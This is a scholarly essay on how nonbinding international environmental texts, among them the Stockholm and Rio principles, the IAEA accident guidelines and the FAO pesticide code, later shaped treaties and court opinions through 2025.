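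Handl considers that doubts about whether this duty was customary law were still possible in 1992 but had become "misplaced" by 2012, given consistent practice and the International Law Commission's articles on preventing cross-border harm. The principle was deleted in 1972 and never returned to the Declaration, but the rule still developed elsewhere.

### The rejected right to a healthy environment

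Seven governments, including those of Colombia, Denmark and the Holy See, wanted the Stockholm Declaration to begin with a right to a wholesome environment. Supporters argued that the Universal Declaration already implied this right in its article on an adequate standard of living. The United States proposed that every human being should have "a right to a healthful and safe environment". Switzerland objected that such an individual right did not fit some national legal systems, including its own.

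The working group's 1971 draft gave everyone "a fundamental right to a safe, healthy and wholesome environment". The next year, the five developing countries behind the first half of Principle 21 replaced it with what became Principle 1, a right to "freedom, equality and adequate conditions of life" in an environment that "permits a life of dignity and well-being". This wording gives people a right to decent living conditions, with the environment only as the setting. The conference rejected proposals to state a right to a healthy environment directly. It spent more effort on the principle's second sentence, where African governments secured the condemnation of apartheid and colonialism.

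Sohn regretted the outcome and noted that replacing "everyone" with "man" weakened the parallel with the Universal Declaration. Commentators still disagree about the compromise. Handl considers it a mistake to find a human right to the environment in Principle 1, while the anniversary essay *In Countless Ways and on an Unprecedented Scale* finds "the seeds" of one there. The drafting history supports Handl's view of what governments agreed in 1972. Principle 1 may still have advanced the idea of such a right, since Shelton credits it with stimulating most of the constitutional provisions on a healthy environment that countries adopted after the conference.

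African governments put a right to a "general satisfactory environment" into their regional human rights charter in 1981, and governments in the Americas followed with a "healthy environment" in a 1988 protocol. In 2012 Handl still wrote that the idea of such a right had "failed to garner general international support". By 2019, more than one hundred states had some form of the right in their constitutions or legislation. On 28 July 2022, the General Assembly recognised a human right to "a clean, healthy and sustainable environment" in resolution 76/300, by 161 votes to none with eight abstentions.

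The resolution keeps only "healthy" from the three adjectives in the 1971 draft, so the idea came back without the rejected phrase. The resolution is also nonbinding, but in 2025 the International Court of Justice treated it as evidence that states accept the right. The Court quoted the Stockholm Declaration in the same passage, but the words it attributed to Principle 1 come from the preamble. The treaties the Court listed as containing the right are all regional.

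## Precaution and shared responsibility in the 1992 Rio Declaration

Two of the Rio Declaration's 27 principles, on precaution and shared responsibility, came out of a bargain between rich and poor countries. As Shelton recounts, industrialised countries thought it essential to include precaution, public information and the idea that polluters should pay. Developing countries demanded a right to development, action on poverty, and recognition that states have "common but differentiated responsibilities". By the fourth and last preparatory session, in March 1992, governments still had no single working text. Seven industrialised and seven developing states then met informally and wrote one, which the conference adopted without amendment.

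Precaution became Principle 15 and shared responsibility became Principle 7. Treaties used both ideas almost immediately, but governments have disagreed ever since about how much of either is law.

### From Bergen to Rio

In environmental policy, precaution means acting against a possible harm before scientists have proved that it will occur. According to the Danish Environmental Protection Agency, the idea first appeared in legislation in West Germany in 1976, under the name *Vorsorgeprinzip*. Ministers responsible for the North Sea took it up in the 1980s.

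The closest precursor to Principle 15 is a declaration that ministers adopted in Bergen, Norway, in May 1990, at a meeting of the UN Economic Commission for Europe, whose members also include the United States and Canada. *All Our Yesterdays*, a climate history blog, reports that 34 governments attended (All Our Yesterdays' *May 16, 1990* (2026)). The key paragraph, reproduced in Parliament of Australia's *Appendix 4* (1999), requires policies to be based on "the precautionary principle" and measures to "anticipate, prevent and attack" the causes of environmental damage. It adds that, where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", a lack of full scientific certainty should not be a reason for postponing measures.

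The last of these sentences is long and distinctive, and Principle 15 repeats most of it. The wording could have reached Rio through the British government. UK Parliament's *Bergen Declaration* contains a minister's answer from June 1990 that the government would follow up the Bergen text in its preparations for the Rio conference.

The Rio drafters still changed the Bergen wording. In the United Nations text of Principle 15, states "shall" widely apply "the precautionary approach", not the "principle". According to Shelton, some states prefer "approach" because they deny that precaution is a legal principle. The drafters also dropped the sentence about anticipating and attacking causes, so Principle 15 gives governments less guidance than the Bergen text on what to do.

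States must apply the precautionary approach "according to their capabilities", a phrase with no counterpart in the Bergen paragraph. The governments at Bergen came from Europe and North America, while those at Rio came from around the world, so the addition was probably part of the bargain with developing countries. It allows a poor state to do less than a rich one, but it does not specify whether money, expertise or something else counts as a capability.

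The Rio Declaration also added "cost-effective" before "measures". Economists usually call a measure cost-effective if it reaches a given goal at the lowest cost. On that reading, the word affects which measure a government should choose. Others use the term loosely for any measure whose benefits justify its cost, and a government could then cite the word to justify doing nothing. Principle 15 does not settle which meaning applies.

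The Rio Declaration kept Bergen's phrase "serious or irreversible" unchanged. Because the two words are alternatives, a government does not have to show that serious damage would also be permanent. Neither text defines the words.

The main sentence is a double negative in both versions. It rules out scientific uncertainty as an excuse for delay but does not order anyone to act, so a government can postpone a measure for another reason without contradicting it. The Rio drafters strengthened "should not" to "shall not", but the declaration is not enforceable.

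### What the treaties kept

The 1992 conventions on climate change and biological diversity each have their own version of the sentence. So does the Cartagena Protocol of 2000, which supplements the biodiversity convention and regulates trade in living modified organisms, such as genetically modified seeds.

| Text | Threat that matters | "Cost-effective" | "According to their capabilities" | Effect of uncertainty |
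|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bergen declaration, 1990 (nonbinding) | "serious or irreversible damage" | No | No | "should not" be a reason to postpone measures |
| Rio Principle 15, 1992 (nonbinding) | Same words | Yes | Yes | "shall not" be a reason to postpone measures |
| Climate convention, Article 3.3, 1992 | Same words | Yes, in a separate clause | No | "should not" be a reason to postpone measures |
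| Biodiversity Convention, preamble, 1992 | "significant reduction or loss of biological diversity" | No | No | "should not" be a reason to postpone measures |
| Cartagena Protocol, Articles 10.6 and 11.8, 2000 | "potential adverse effects" | No | No | "shall not prevent" an importing country from deciding |

The climate convention is in some ways closer to Bergen than to Rio. Under it, parties should take precautionary measures to "anticipate, prevent or minimize" the causes of climate change. This restores part of a Bergen sentence that Principle 15 omits, with "minimize" in place of "attack". The convention also uses Bergen's "should" instead of Rio's "shall", so the binding treaty has a weaker verb than the nonbinding declaration. According to the United Nations, more than 140 states negotiated the convention in under 17 months.

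The convention is clearer about cost. Climate policies should be cost-effective so as to secure "global benefits at the lowest possible cost", which is how economists use the term "cost-effective". A government can use this clause to argue for a cheaper measure, but it is a weak argument for taking no measure at all.

The Convention on Biological Diversity has an article on the duty not to harm other states but mentions precaution only in its preamble. The preamble sets a lower threshold for precaution than Rio does, since a "significant reduction" in biological diversity does not have to be serious or irreversible. It also omits Rio's condition that measures be cost-effective. The drafters may have accepted this broader wording because a preamble does not create binding obligations.

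The Cartagena Protocol cites Principle 15 and also rewrites it as a rule. Article 1 sets out the treaty's objective "in accordance with the precautionary approach contained in Principle 15". Under Articles 10.6 and 11.8, an importing country may take a decision, "as appropriate", to avoid or reduce possible harm even if scientists know too little about that harm. Article 10.6 covers organisms meant for release into the importing country's environment, and Article 11.8 covers those meant for food, animal feed or processing.

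In Principle 15, governments agreed not to use uncertainty as an excuse for their own inaction, whereas the Cartagena Protocol permits an importing government to act against an exporter's product, typically by refusing a shipment. An exporter could argue that Article 1 of the Protocol, by referring to Principle 15, brings back its threshold of "serious or irreversible" damage. The stronger view is that the threshold does not apply, because the drafters left it out of their detailed rule for import decisions.

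### How mining regulations made Principle 15 binding

The deep seabed beyond national waters, which lawyers call "the Area", holds metals that companies want to mine. The International Seabed Authority, an organisation of states under the UN's law of the sea convention, controls access. A company can explore there only if a state sponsors it, and the sponsor must see that the company follows the rules. Nauru, a very small Pacific state, wanted to sponsor a company but feared it might have to pay for an accident. The Authority then asked a court what sponsors must do and when they must pay for damage.

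In its 2011 advisory opinion, *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area*, the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) considered the International Seabed Authority's regulations on exploring for polymetallic nodules and polymetallic sulphides. Both sets of regulations provide that sponsoring states "shall apply a precautionary approach, as reflected in Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration". The Chamber held that this turns the Declaration's nonbinding statement into a binding obligation.

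The regulations, which were already binding on sponsors, are a clear example of incorporation by reference. They cited Principle 15 instead of stating a new rule on precaution, so they also adopted its qualifiers. The Chamber pointed out that the second sentence of Principle 15 covers only threats of serious or irreversible damage and only cost-effective measures.

The phrase "according to their capabilities" had the most practical effect. The Chamber had concluded that developing states that sponsor mining do not generally have lighter duties. It feared that companies from rich countries could otherwise set up subsidiaries in poor ones to escape strict rules, leading to a spread of sponsors "of convenience", much as shipowners register vessels under lenient flags. The duty of precaution was an exception because the regulations cite Principle 15, which mentions capabilities. Precautionary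 requirements may therefore be stricter for developed sponsors than for developing ones.

The judges then limited the exception. They called "capabilities" a "broad and imprecise" reference to the differences between rich and poor states. The test in a particular case is the scientific knowledge and technical capability available to the state in the relevant field. The sulphides regulations also require "best environmental practices", and the Chamber held that the allowance for capabilities does not apply to that duty, because the duty does not come from Principle 15.

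A sponsoring state is liable only if it failed to meet its own responsibilities and the failure caused damage. If the standard of precaution is lower for a state with few scientists, that state is less likely to have failed. A phrase in the nonbinding Rio Declaration could therefore affect whether a poor country pays for an accident on the ocean floor.

The Chamber also based precaution on sponsors' general duty of due diligence to prevent damage by their contractors. Even where the regulations do not apply, a sponsor would breach that duty if it ignored "plausible indications of potential risks" because the scientific evidence was incomplete. This duty does not depend on Principle 15, so the qualifier "according to their capabilities" does not obviously apply to it. Elsewhere in the opinion, the Chamber held that the general duties of sponsors apply equally to all, but it did not explain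 how this fits with a duty of precaution that varies with capabilities.

The Chamber observed that many treaties now reflect the wording of Principle 15 and that this had "initiated a trend" towards making precaution part of customary law. It counted the seabed regulations as reinforcing that trend, but did not hold that precaution had already become a customary rule.

The case also shows that the choice between "approach" and "principle" may matter little. The standard contract for sulphides exploration obliges the company to apply a "precautionary approach", but the French text of the same clause uses "principle". The Chamber noted the difference but attached no consequence to it.

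### The American objections to Principle 7

Under Principle 7, all states have a duty to cooperate in protecting the Earth's ecosystem. Their responsibilities are common but differentiated, because some states have done more than others to damage the global environment. Developed countries "acknowledge the responsibility that they bear" because of the pressure their societies place on the environment and the technology and money they command. Shelton identifies states' part in causing the problem and their capacity to remedy it as the two grounds for treating them differently here.

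If rich countries must do more because they have more money, their duty resembles leadership or aid, but if they must do more because they caused the damage, it looks more like a debt.

The United States addressed this in an interpretive statement for the conference record. It accepted that Principle 7 highlights a special leadership role for developed countries, based on their industrial development, experience, wealth and technical expertise. It rejected any interpretation that implied it recognised international obligations or liabilities, or that reduced developing countries' responsibilities. In effect, the United States accepted that developed countries have a special role because of their capacity, but not because they caused environmental damage. In the same statement, it repeated its opposition to a right to development.

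An interpretive statement does not change the text for anyone else, but it makes it hard to argue later that the United States accepted liability by joining the consensus at Rio.

American negotiators had already pursued the same aim in the climate convention, where the wording would be binding. According to a 1993 commentary by Daniel Bodansky, an American international lawyer, developing countries wanted the convention to include an article on principles. The United States objected that the article's legal status would be unclear, since background belongs in a preamble and duties belong among the commitments. It lost that argument, but Bodansky reports that it obtained three changes to the article, which became Article 3.

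The negotiators added an opening sentence to Article 3 of the climate convention, under which the principles "guide" the parties in carrying out the convention. They also replaced "States" with "Parties" throughout the article and inserted "inter alia" ("among other things") so that parties could take other principles into account. Bodansky explains that these changes were meant to prevent the argument that the principles were customary law binding on all states. In the American view, Article 3 would apply only to parties, and only when they were implementing that treaty.

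Article 3.1 contains a longer form of the phrase from Principle 7. Parties should protect the climate in accordance with their "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities", and developed countries should "take the lead". The convention omits Principle 7's sentence in which developed countries acknowledge their responsibility. Its preamble instead notes as a fact that the largest share of past and present emissions came from developed countries.

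### From Article 3 to the Paris Agreement

The climate convention also divided countries by name. Its Annex I lists the industrialised ones, and several of the convention's obligations apply only to them. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emission targets for Annex I countries and no new commitments for the rest. The protocol refers to common but differentiated responsibilities only once, in an article on the duties of all parties.

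By the 2010s, the country lists in the climate convention's annexes were out of date. The United States (2024) noted in its written statement to the International Court of Justice that some countries outside Annex I had come to have higher incomes per person, or a larger share of historical emissions, than many countries on the list. In Durban in 2011, governments decided to negotiate a new agreement under a mandate that mentioned neither the annexes nor the categories of "developed" and "developing" countries.

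In November 2014, the United States and China jointly announced their commitment to a climate agreement reflecting common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities, "in light of different national circumstances". The quoted words were new to the formula. A UN climate conference in Lima adopted them a month later, and in December 2015 the Paris Agreement included them in its preamble, Article 2.2 and two paragraphs of Article 4.

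The formula moved from a nonbinding statement by two governments into a worldwide treaty in thirteen months, whereas the articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights took eighteen years to reach the Covenants. The two governments were the largest emitters, and each had long been a leading advocate for its side of the argument, so other countries had strong reasons to adopt a phrase that both accepted.

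The United States maintains that the added words changed the formula's meaning because they suggest a spectrum of countries with different circumstances rather than two fixed groups. Under Article 4.3, each country's successive climate plans should reflect "its" responsibilities and capabilities, and the United States argues that the singular pronoun supports this reading. The formula still includes causation, which the United States refused to accept in 1992, but it now also refers to national circumstances.

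Article 2.2, the most general of the three provisions, states that the Paris Agreement "will be implemented to reflect equity" and the extended formula. The United States told the Court that this sentence describes how the negotiators had designed the Agreement, and that the formula is not an "overarching gloss or guide" for interpreting everything else.

### How the Court sorted the principles in 2025

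The International Court of Justice gave its advisory opinion on climate change in July 2025. The General Assembly had asked what international law requires of states, so the Court had to decide what legal weight the Rio principles have.

The Court identified two duties under customary law as the most relevant: states must use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the environment, and they must cooperate to protect it. It separately classed sustainable development, common but differentiated responsibilities, equity, fairness between generations, and precaution as "guiding principles" for interpreting and applying treaties and customary rules. The Court added that in the climate treaties these principles are not "standalone obligations", so failing to follow one is not in itself a breach.

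The Court cited Principle 7's call for cooperation, together with a similar principle from Stockholm and related state practice, in finding that cooperation is a customary duty. But it treated the principle's next sentence, on differentiated responsibilities, as a guide that "does not establish new obligations".

Principle 16, on making polluters pay, fared worst. Industrialised countries demanded it in 1992, but its text is heavily qualified. Under it, national authorities "should endeavour" to promote the approach that the polluter should "in principle" bear the cost. The Court found that the principle does not appear in the climate treaties and is not accepted as applying directly between states, so it left the principle out of the applicable law.

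The American drafting of 1992 seems to have only partly succeeded. The Court's category of guiding principles matches the word "guided" in the opening sentence of Article 3. The words "Parties" and "to implement its provisions" were supposed to confine differentiated responsibilities to the climate treaties, but the Court held that the principle guides interpretation across international environmental law, and cited Principle 7 as support. The limits the United States had obtained in the treaty did not apply to the Declaration, which refers to "States".

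The Court also rejected the American reading of Article 2.2 in substance, since it used the formula as a guide to the Paris Agreement's obligations. But its interpretation of the formula itself was close to the American one. It described a spectrum from the richest states and heaviest historical emitters to the least developed states. Between them are states that have developed considerably since 1992, some of which now emit a great deal and have the means to do more. Differences in what states owe cannot rest merely on the labels "developed" and "developing", and a state's duties grow as its economy does.

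Foster notes in *Principles of International Environmental Law, including CBDR* that the obvious example is China, though the Court did not name it. Judge Xue Hanqin, who is Chinese, disagreed with the majority and thought the idea of a spectrum distorted the foundations of the climate treaties. Her objection has some basis in the texts, since the 1992 convention lists countries by name and those lists remain in force. The Court's reading fits the Paris Agreement better than it fits the convention.

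A state's capabilities now matter well beyond precaution. In 2011, the Seabed Disputes Chamber treated them as an exception introduced by the reference to Principle 15. In 2025, the International Court of Justice called them "a key factor" in how much care any state must take to prevent significant harm. It relied mainly on its own earlier phrase "all the means at its disposal", which implies that a state with more means must do more, and on a 2001 commentary by the International Law Commission. But the Court added that a lack of means cannot justify undue delay or a general exemption.

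### Is precaution now law?

Courts had for years avoided deciding whether precaution was a rule of customary international law. The World Trade Organization's appeals judges declined to decide in 1998, in a dispute over hormone-treated beef. In its 2010 judgment on the pulp mills dispute between Argentina and Uruguay, the International Court of Justice said only that a precautionary approach "may be relevant" in interpreting the treaty between them. Shelton called precaution the most debated of the Rio principles.

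The 2025 opinion did not settle the status of precaution either. The Court wrote "precautionary approach or principle" throughout, which avoids the old dispute over which noun to use, and it listed precaution as a guiding principle rather than a customary duty. By the Court's account, Article 3.3 of the 1992 convention states precaution, while the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement incorporate it only by reference, through preambles in which the parties say they are guided by the convention's principles. The wording of the seabed regulations, "shall apply", is much firmer.

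Precaution nevertheless gained legal force through the duty of due diligence. The Court adopted the 2011 Chamber's conclusion that a state fails to take proper care if it disregards plausible indications of a potential risk. The Court also said that states "should" not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to delay preventive action, and it quoted Principle 15 in support, including the term "cost-effective". A government that ignores early warnings of significant harm can therefore breach customary law, even though precaution is not a separate customary rule.

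This route may require states to address less severe harm than Principle 15 does. The customary duty concerns "significant" harm, which the International Law Commission has explained need not be "serious". The Chamber's test of plausible risk also does not require the damage to be serious or irreversible. A state that relied on the Rio wording to ignore a plausible risk of significant but reversible damage would have a weak defence.

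Other nonbinding texts can influence binding law in the same way. The Court held that the standards for due diligence "may arise from binding and non-binding norms", including recommended technical practices. The Congressional Research Service's *World Court Details Countries’ Climate Obligations* notes that advisory opinions, though not binding, may serve as evidence of international law.

Bodansky suggested in *Customary (and Not So Customary) International Environmental Law* that arguments over whether a norm is customary may be misplaced, and that lawmakers would do better to write norms into concrete treaties. The seabed regulations support this advice, because sponsors of exploration have owed a duty of precaution since the Authority adopted the rules, whether or not precaution is customary law.

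Foster notes that where no such rules exist, the uncertainty may affect a state's responsibility for past emissions, because that responsibility may depend on when the state should have acted. If precaution was already part of proper care, that date could be when a prudent government would have responded to incomplete evidence, which might be before scientists became sure. The Court left the responsibility of particular states, and the question of timing, to future cases.

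## Voluntary warning procedures for nuclear accidents and hazardous chemicals

Governments deleted the duty to inform other states from the Stockholm Declaration in 1972 and restored it in general terms at Rio in 1992. In the meantime, international organisations had written voluntary procedures for two dangers, nuclear accidents and trade in hazardous chemicals. Governments replaced the nuclear procedure with a treaty after twenty months and the chemical procedure after almost thirteen years.

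### The 1985 guidelines on nuclear accidents

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an organisation of states that promotes civil nuclear energy and inspects nuclear sites. In June 1982 a group of experts advised it that an accident near a border could seriously affect a neighbouring country, which might have no nuclear installations and little ability to cope. Another group, with participants from 19 countries including the Soviet Union and the United States, met in May 1984. The agency published its recommendations in January 1985 as *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange*.

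The experts wrote for neighbouring states that wanted to make agreements with each other. They recommended that these agreements treat an event as reportable if a release of radioactive material had crossed a border or might cross one, and "could be of radiological safety significance".

They also proposed a practical way to apply this test. They assumed that each plant operator had an emergency plan that sorted accidents into categories, with planning zones around the plant where the public might need protection. If the plan led the operator to alert the authorities outside the plant, and a zone extended across the border, the neighbouring country's authorities should hear of it "forthwith". Much of the decision would then depend on categories and maps drawn up beforehand, and less on an official's judgement during the accident.

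On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government announced the accident on 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power station about 1,100 kilometres away had detected the fallout. The experts' definition of a reportable event would have covered Chernobyl, but their practical test would not have required notifying Sweden, because no planning zone extends that far.

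The IAEA's members met in a special session in September and adopted the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) five months to the day after the Chernobyl explosion. The convention entered into force on 27 October.

### What the nuclear convention kept and changed

| Question | Guidelines, 1985 (nonbinding) | Convention, 1986 (treaty) |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report? | A release that might cross or has crossed a border and "could be of radiological safety significance" | An actual or likely release that has crossed or may cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance for another State" |
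| Who receives it? | Neighbouring states that have made an agreement | Every state that is or may be "physically affected", and the IAEA |
| Who decides that an event is significant? | Partly settled in advance by the operator's emergency plan | In practice, the state responsible for the facility |
| What must the report contain? | Seven kinds of information | The same seven in more detail, plus the cause and the predicted behaviour of the release |
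| Is the information confidential? | Yes | Only if the reporting state supplies it in confidence |
| Does it cover military facilities? | Not mentioned | Not mentioned, but it covers "any nuclear reactor wherever located" |

The convention does not cite the guidelines, but its drafters almost certainly used them. The phrase about radiological safety significance is long and unusual, and the same organisation had published it twenty months earlier. The lists of information also match closely. Both include data on "meteorological and hydrological conditions, necessary for forecasting" the spread of the release, with the same unneeded comma.

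The convention is considerably broader in scope than the guidelines. It covers reactors, fuel plants, waste sites, transport and the radioactive power sources of spacecraft. It applies to a state's own activities and to those of people or companies "under its jurisdiction or control", which echoes Principle 21 of the Stockholm Declaration. The state must still give notice "forthwith", as in the guidelines, but it must now notify distant countries as well as neighbours.

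They also dropped most of the guidelines' advice on preparation, such as joint emergency exercises, comparable methods of measuring radiation, and simultaneous public announcements on both sides of a border. Omitting the experts' view that a neighbouring state should not normally protect its people earlier or more strictly than the state where the accident happened was probably an improvement. Soviet authorities took about 36 hours to begin evacuating the town nearest to Chernobyl, so this advice would have tied other countries to a slow response.

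The convention also omits the link between reporting and the operator's emergency plan and does not replace it. Neither text defines "significance" by a dose or quantity of radiation. A government that wants to hide an accident can therefore claim that it expected no significant effect abroad. The same difficulty arises with AI companies' promises to report serious incidents. The IAEA passes on the notices it receives but has no power under the convention to declare an accident reportable. An affected state can take a dispute to arbitration or the International Court of Justice if a year of consultations fails to settle it, but any state may opt out of this procedure when it joins.

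The convention has no exemption for military sites, and on a plain reading "any nuclear reactor wherever located" includes the reactor of a naval submarine. Nuclear weapons are not on the convention's list of facilities and activities, so an accident with a warhead would fall under Article 3, under which states "may notify" others of accidents outside the list. A government that said nothing about such an accident would not breach the convention.

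### Why the 1985 pesticide code left out consent

The trade in pesticides raised a different problem. Companies could sell a product abroad after their own government had banned it at home, often to countries with no system for testing or registering pesticides. Under a rule of "prior informed consent", no one may export a listed chemical against the decision of the importing country's government. (The "free, prior and informed consent" of Indigenous peoples is a different idea with a similar name.)

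The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) began work on a voluntary code in the early 1980s and adopted it as the *International Code of Conduct on the Distribution and Use of Pesticides* on 28 November 1985. Under Article 9, a government that bans or severely restricts a pesticide should notify other countries and explain its reasons. If exports continue, it should send the importing country a reminder, if possible before the first shipment. The exporter does not have to wait for an answer.

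The model for Article 9 was also voluntary. In February 1985 a British minister told Parliament that the government welcomed FAO's intention to make the article conform to a provisional notification scheme of the UN Environment Programme, or UNEP (Hansard, 1985).

The code's introduction argues that climate, crops and pests in the tropics differ from those in the countries that make pesticides, so an exporting government cannot judge whether a product is suitable there, and the importing country's authorities must do so. This argument could have supported requiring the importing country's consent. Article 9 gave those authorities information for their judgement but did not oblige anyone to respect their decision.

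An earlier draft had gone further by including the principle of consent. In the FAO debate of November 1985, Malaysia's delegate called the text, by then in its tenth draft, "rather watered down" and preferred the earlier version. Ecuador and the Philippines asked for the principle to be restored. Congo's delegate supported them and pointed to Bhopal in India, where a gas leak from a pesticide factory had killed thousands of people the previous December. Portugal's delegate urged the large exporting countries to put Article 9 into effect quickly. In twenty years of registering pesticides, Portugal had received regular notice of bans from only one exporting country.

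In 1987 Venezuela's delegate told the FAO conference that most delegations had wanted the principle of consent in the 1985 code but had set it aside to reach consensus, on the understanding that the first revision would include it. That year Venezuela, Colombia, the Philippines and Zambia proposed an amendment that would require the exporting country to obtain the importing government's consent.

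Some exporting countries resisted. One had argued in 1985 that consent might conflict with the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main world trade treaty of the time, and Brazil's delegate complained that others were citing bureaucracy and commercial interests. Argentina supported the amendment but wanted a clause ensuring it would not delay imports. The Nordic countries were ready to accept the amendment but said they could also agree to more technical preparation if that would produce a consensus. The conference chose more preparation and decided to put the principle into the code within two years.

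Delegates also debated the results of a small experiment. The Netherlands had invited 160 countries to join a voluntary consent scheme. Dutch industry sent only eight notifications, five of which were answered after a reminder. Venezuela's delegate did not accept these results as a reason to reject consent. The invitations had often not reached the officials concerned, and many importing countries had no authority in charge of pesticides.

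### The voluntary procedure of 1989

UNEP added a prior informed consent procedure to its *London Guidelines for the Exchange of Information on Chemicals in International Trade* in May 1989, and FAO amended its code to match in November. The two organisations agreed to run the procedure jointly, with FAO handling pesticides and UNEP industrial chemicals.

1. A government that bans or severely restricts a chemical for health or environmental reasons notifies UNEP's register of toxic chemicals.
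2. If the measure meets the definitions, the register sends the participating countries a document on the chemical's uses, dangers and alternatives.
3. Each importing country has 90 days to reply. It can permit imports, prohibit them or permit them on conditions, or it can send an interim reply that asks for more time, information or help.
4. The register circulates the replies, and exporting governments pass them on to their industries.
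5. Exporting governments take steps, within their legal authority, to prevent exports that go against the replies.

Most of these steps address a difficulty raised in earlier debates. The 1987 amendment seemed to require consent just before an export. Under the 1989 procedure, a country instead makes a standing decision on all future imports of a chemical, which greatly reduces the risk of delay that had worried Argentina. Each country also names an authority to receive and answer the documents. A country's decision must apply equally to every foreign supplier and to domestic production for the home market, to meet the trade objection.

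The Dutch trial had shown that many governments would not reply, so the guidelines say that if a participating country does not answer, exporters should not ship the chemical there until its government expressly agrees. The exceptions are pesticides the country has already registered and chemicals it has otherwise allowed. The rule protects countries with too few officials to reply, without disrupting existing lawful trade.

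To start the procedure, UNEP listed every chemical that at least ten countries had banned or severely restricted. Chemicals that five to nine countries had banned or severely restricted went through an informal consultation first. After this starting phase, a single country's ban was enough to bring a chemical into the procedure if it met the definitions.

The FAO conference that approved the amendment also discussed how to extend it. Many members wanted to include pesticides that manufacturers had withdrawn for health or environmental reasons, and pesticides that companies exported without ever submitting them for registration. Other proposals included a six-month deadline for reporting a ban. The conference postponed these changes because it considered keeping the consensus essential. Many members were also concerned that the code was nonbinding and proposed that FAO explore a binding instrument.

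### What the Rotterdam Convention changed

The decision to write a treaty came from another nonbinding text, Agenda 21, the action plan that governments adopted alongside the Rio Declaration in 1992. It called for a binding instrument on prior informed consent by 2000. According to an overview of the *Rotterdam Convention*, FAO's council authorised negotiations in 1994 and UNEP's governing body did so in 1995. Negotiators finished the text in March 1998, and governments adopted it in Rotterdam on 10 September. It entered into force on 24 February 2004.

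The preamble of the *Rotterdam Convention on the Prior Informed Consent Procedure* (1998) refers to UNEP and FAO's work in running the voluntary procedure, so the convention's origin is clear from its own text. Hough, in *Rotterdam Convention on the Prior Informed Consent Procedure*, describes the convention as giving legal force to Article 9 of the FAO code. That is true of the article as amended in 1989, but the original did not require consent.

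| | FAO code, 1985 (nonbinding) | Joint procedure, 1989 (nonbinding) | Rotterdam Convention, 1998 (treaty) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importing country | Receives information | Decides on future imports | Decides on future imports |
| Time to decide | Not set | 90 days | Nine months |
| If it does not reply | Exports may go ahead | No exports without explicit consent, with exceptions for chemicals it already allows | A similar rule, but only for one year |
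| How a chemical is listed | No list | One country's ban is enough, after the starting list | Bans in two regions of the world, review by an expert committee, then consensus of the parties |
| Exporting government | "should" notify | "should" try to prevent exports that go against decisions | "shall" ensure that its exporters comply |

Some of the changes favour importing countries. Exporting governments must now pass laws or take administrative measures to make companies respect import decisions. The definition of a banned chemical includes products that manufacturers withdrew, if there is clear evidence that they did so to protect health or the environment, a change proposed in 1989 and adopted nine years later. A developing country that has problems with a severely hazardous pesticide under local conditions can propose it for listing without banning it first, whereas the 1989 guidelines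 left such products to a group of experts.

The longer reply period suggests that 90 days had been too short for many governments. But the rule for governments that do not reply became weaker, because its protection now ends after a year.

The change to listing has mattered most. Under the voluntary procedure, officials checked whether a national ban met the definitions. Under the treaty, an expert committee makes a similar check and recommends chemicals, but the parties must then agree unanimously to add them to the list in Annex III. A single country can therefore block a chemical, including one it produces or exports. Exporting governments probably tolerated easy listing under the voluntary procedure because it did not bind them.

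Listing has a fairly modest effect. Christine Fuell, who was acting head of the treaty's secretariat, said in the BRS Conventions' *Making Visible the Invisible* that it "does not constitute a ban". Countries can still agree to import the product. Even so, some governments have fought listings for years, because listing shows every potential buyer that other countries have found the product dangerous.

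### Results of the consensus rule

The treaty had 167 parties in 2025, and its list had grown from 27 chemicals at adoption to 56, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025). At their 2025 conference, the parties added the pesticide carbosulfan and certain formulations of another pesticide, fenthion, which they had failed to list in 2022, but could not agree on eight other candidates.

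Chrysotile, the most widely used form of asbestos, is the best-known case of the parties failing to list a chemical. They have agreed that chrysotile and certain formulations of the weedkiller paraquat meet every legal criterion for listing, but at one conference after another they have not reached consensus on listing either. Dozens of countries have banned asbestos, and under the 1989 procedure a ban in one of them would have been enough to start the consent process.

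Some of the chemicals blocked in 2025 were already subject to other treaties, including mercury, methyl bromide and the pesticide chlorpyrifos, according to IISD's *BRS COPs Protect Health and Environment by Making Visible the Invisible*. Chlorpyrifos caused particular frustration because governments at the same joint meeting had just agreed to phase it out under the Stockholm Convention on persistent pollutants. Many of the same states were willing to end its production, with exemptions, but a few would not give importing countries a formal say over its trade. EnviroNews Nigeria reports that the parties will return to mercury in 2027.

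In 2023 some parties tried to get around the consensus rule by proposing a new annex for chemicals that had failed to gain consensus. Its consent procedure would have applied only between countries that ratified the annex. The proposal narrowly missed the three-quarters majority needed to add it.

The queue is still growing. The expert committee had up to 22 new notifications to review at its September 2026 meeting, covering eight more chemicals, including the weedkiller atrazine, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *22nd Meeting of the Chemical Review Committee (CRC-22)* (2026).

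The voluntary code remains in use alongside the treaty. The foreword to its later version, FAO and WHO's *The International Code of Conduct on Pesticide Management* (2014), presents the code as a complement to binding instruments such as the Rotterdam Convention. The code covers matters that the treaty does not, such as how companies should test and advertise pesticides.

### Did the existing guidelines make the nuclear treaty possible?

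After Chernobyl created the political pressure for a convention, negotiators took much of its text from the guidelines. Soviet and American experts had already helped write the definition of a reportable event and the list of information to exchange, so the 1986 negotiators could start from wording both sides knew. The IAEA had also published guidelines on emergency assistance in 1984, and governments adopted a convention on that subject at the same special session.

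The pesticide code shows that a disaster and a ready text do not always lead governments to adopt a rule. FAO's members adopted the code less than a year after Bhopal, which Hough says inspired it, but they left out the consent clause that had been in an earlier draft. Bhopal was a factory accident whose victims all lived in one country, and a consent rule for exports would not have prevented it. Fallout from Chernobyl reached many countries, including rich ones that could press for a treaty. Reporting an accident also causes a government only some embarrassment, and other countries' instruments may reveal the release anyway, whereas a consent rule lets a customer refuse to buy.

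The rules on entry into force explain part of the difference in speed. The nuclear convention needed the consent of only three states, which could give it by signature alone, and three did so on the day it opened for signature. The Rotterdam Convention needed fifty ratifications, which took more than five years.

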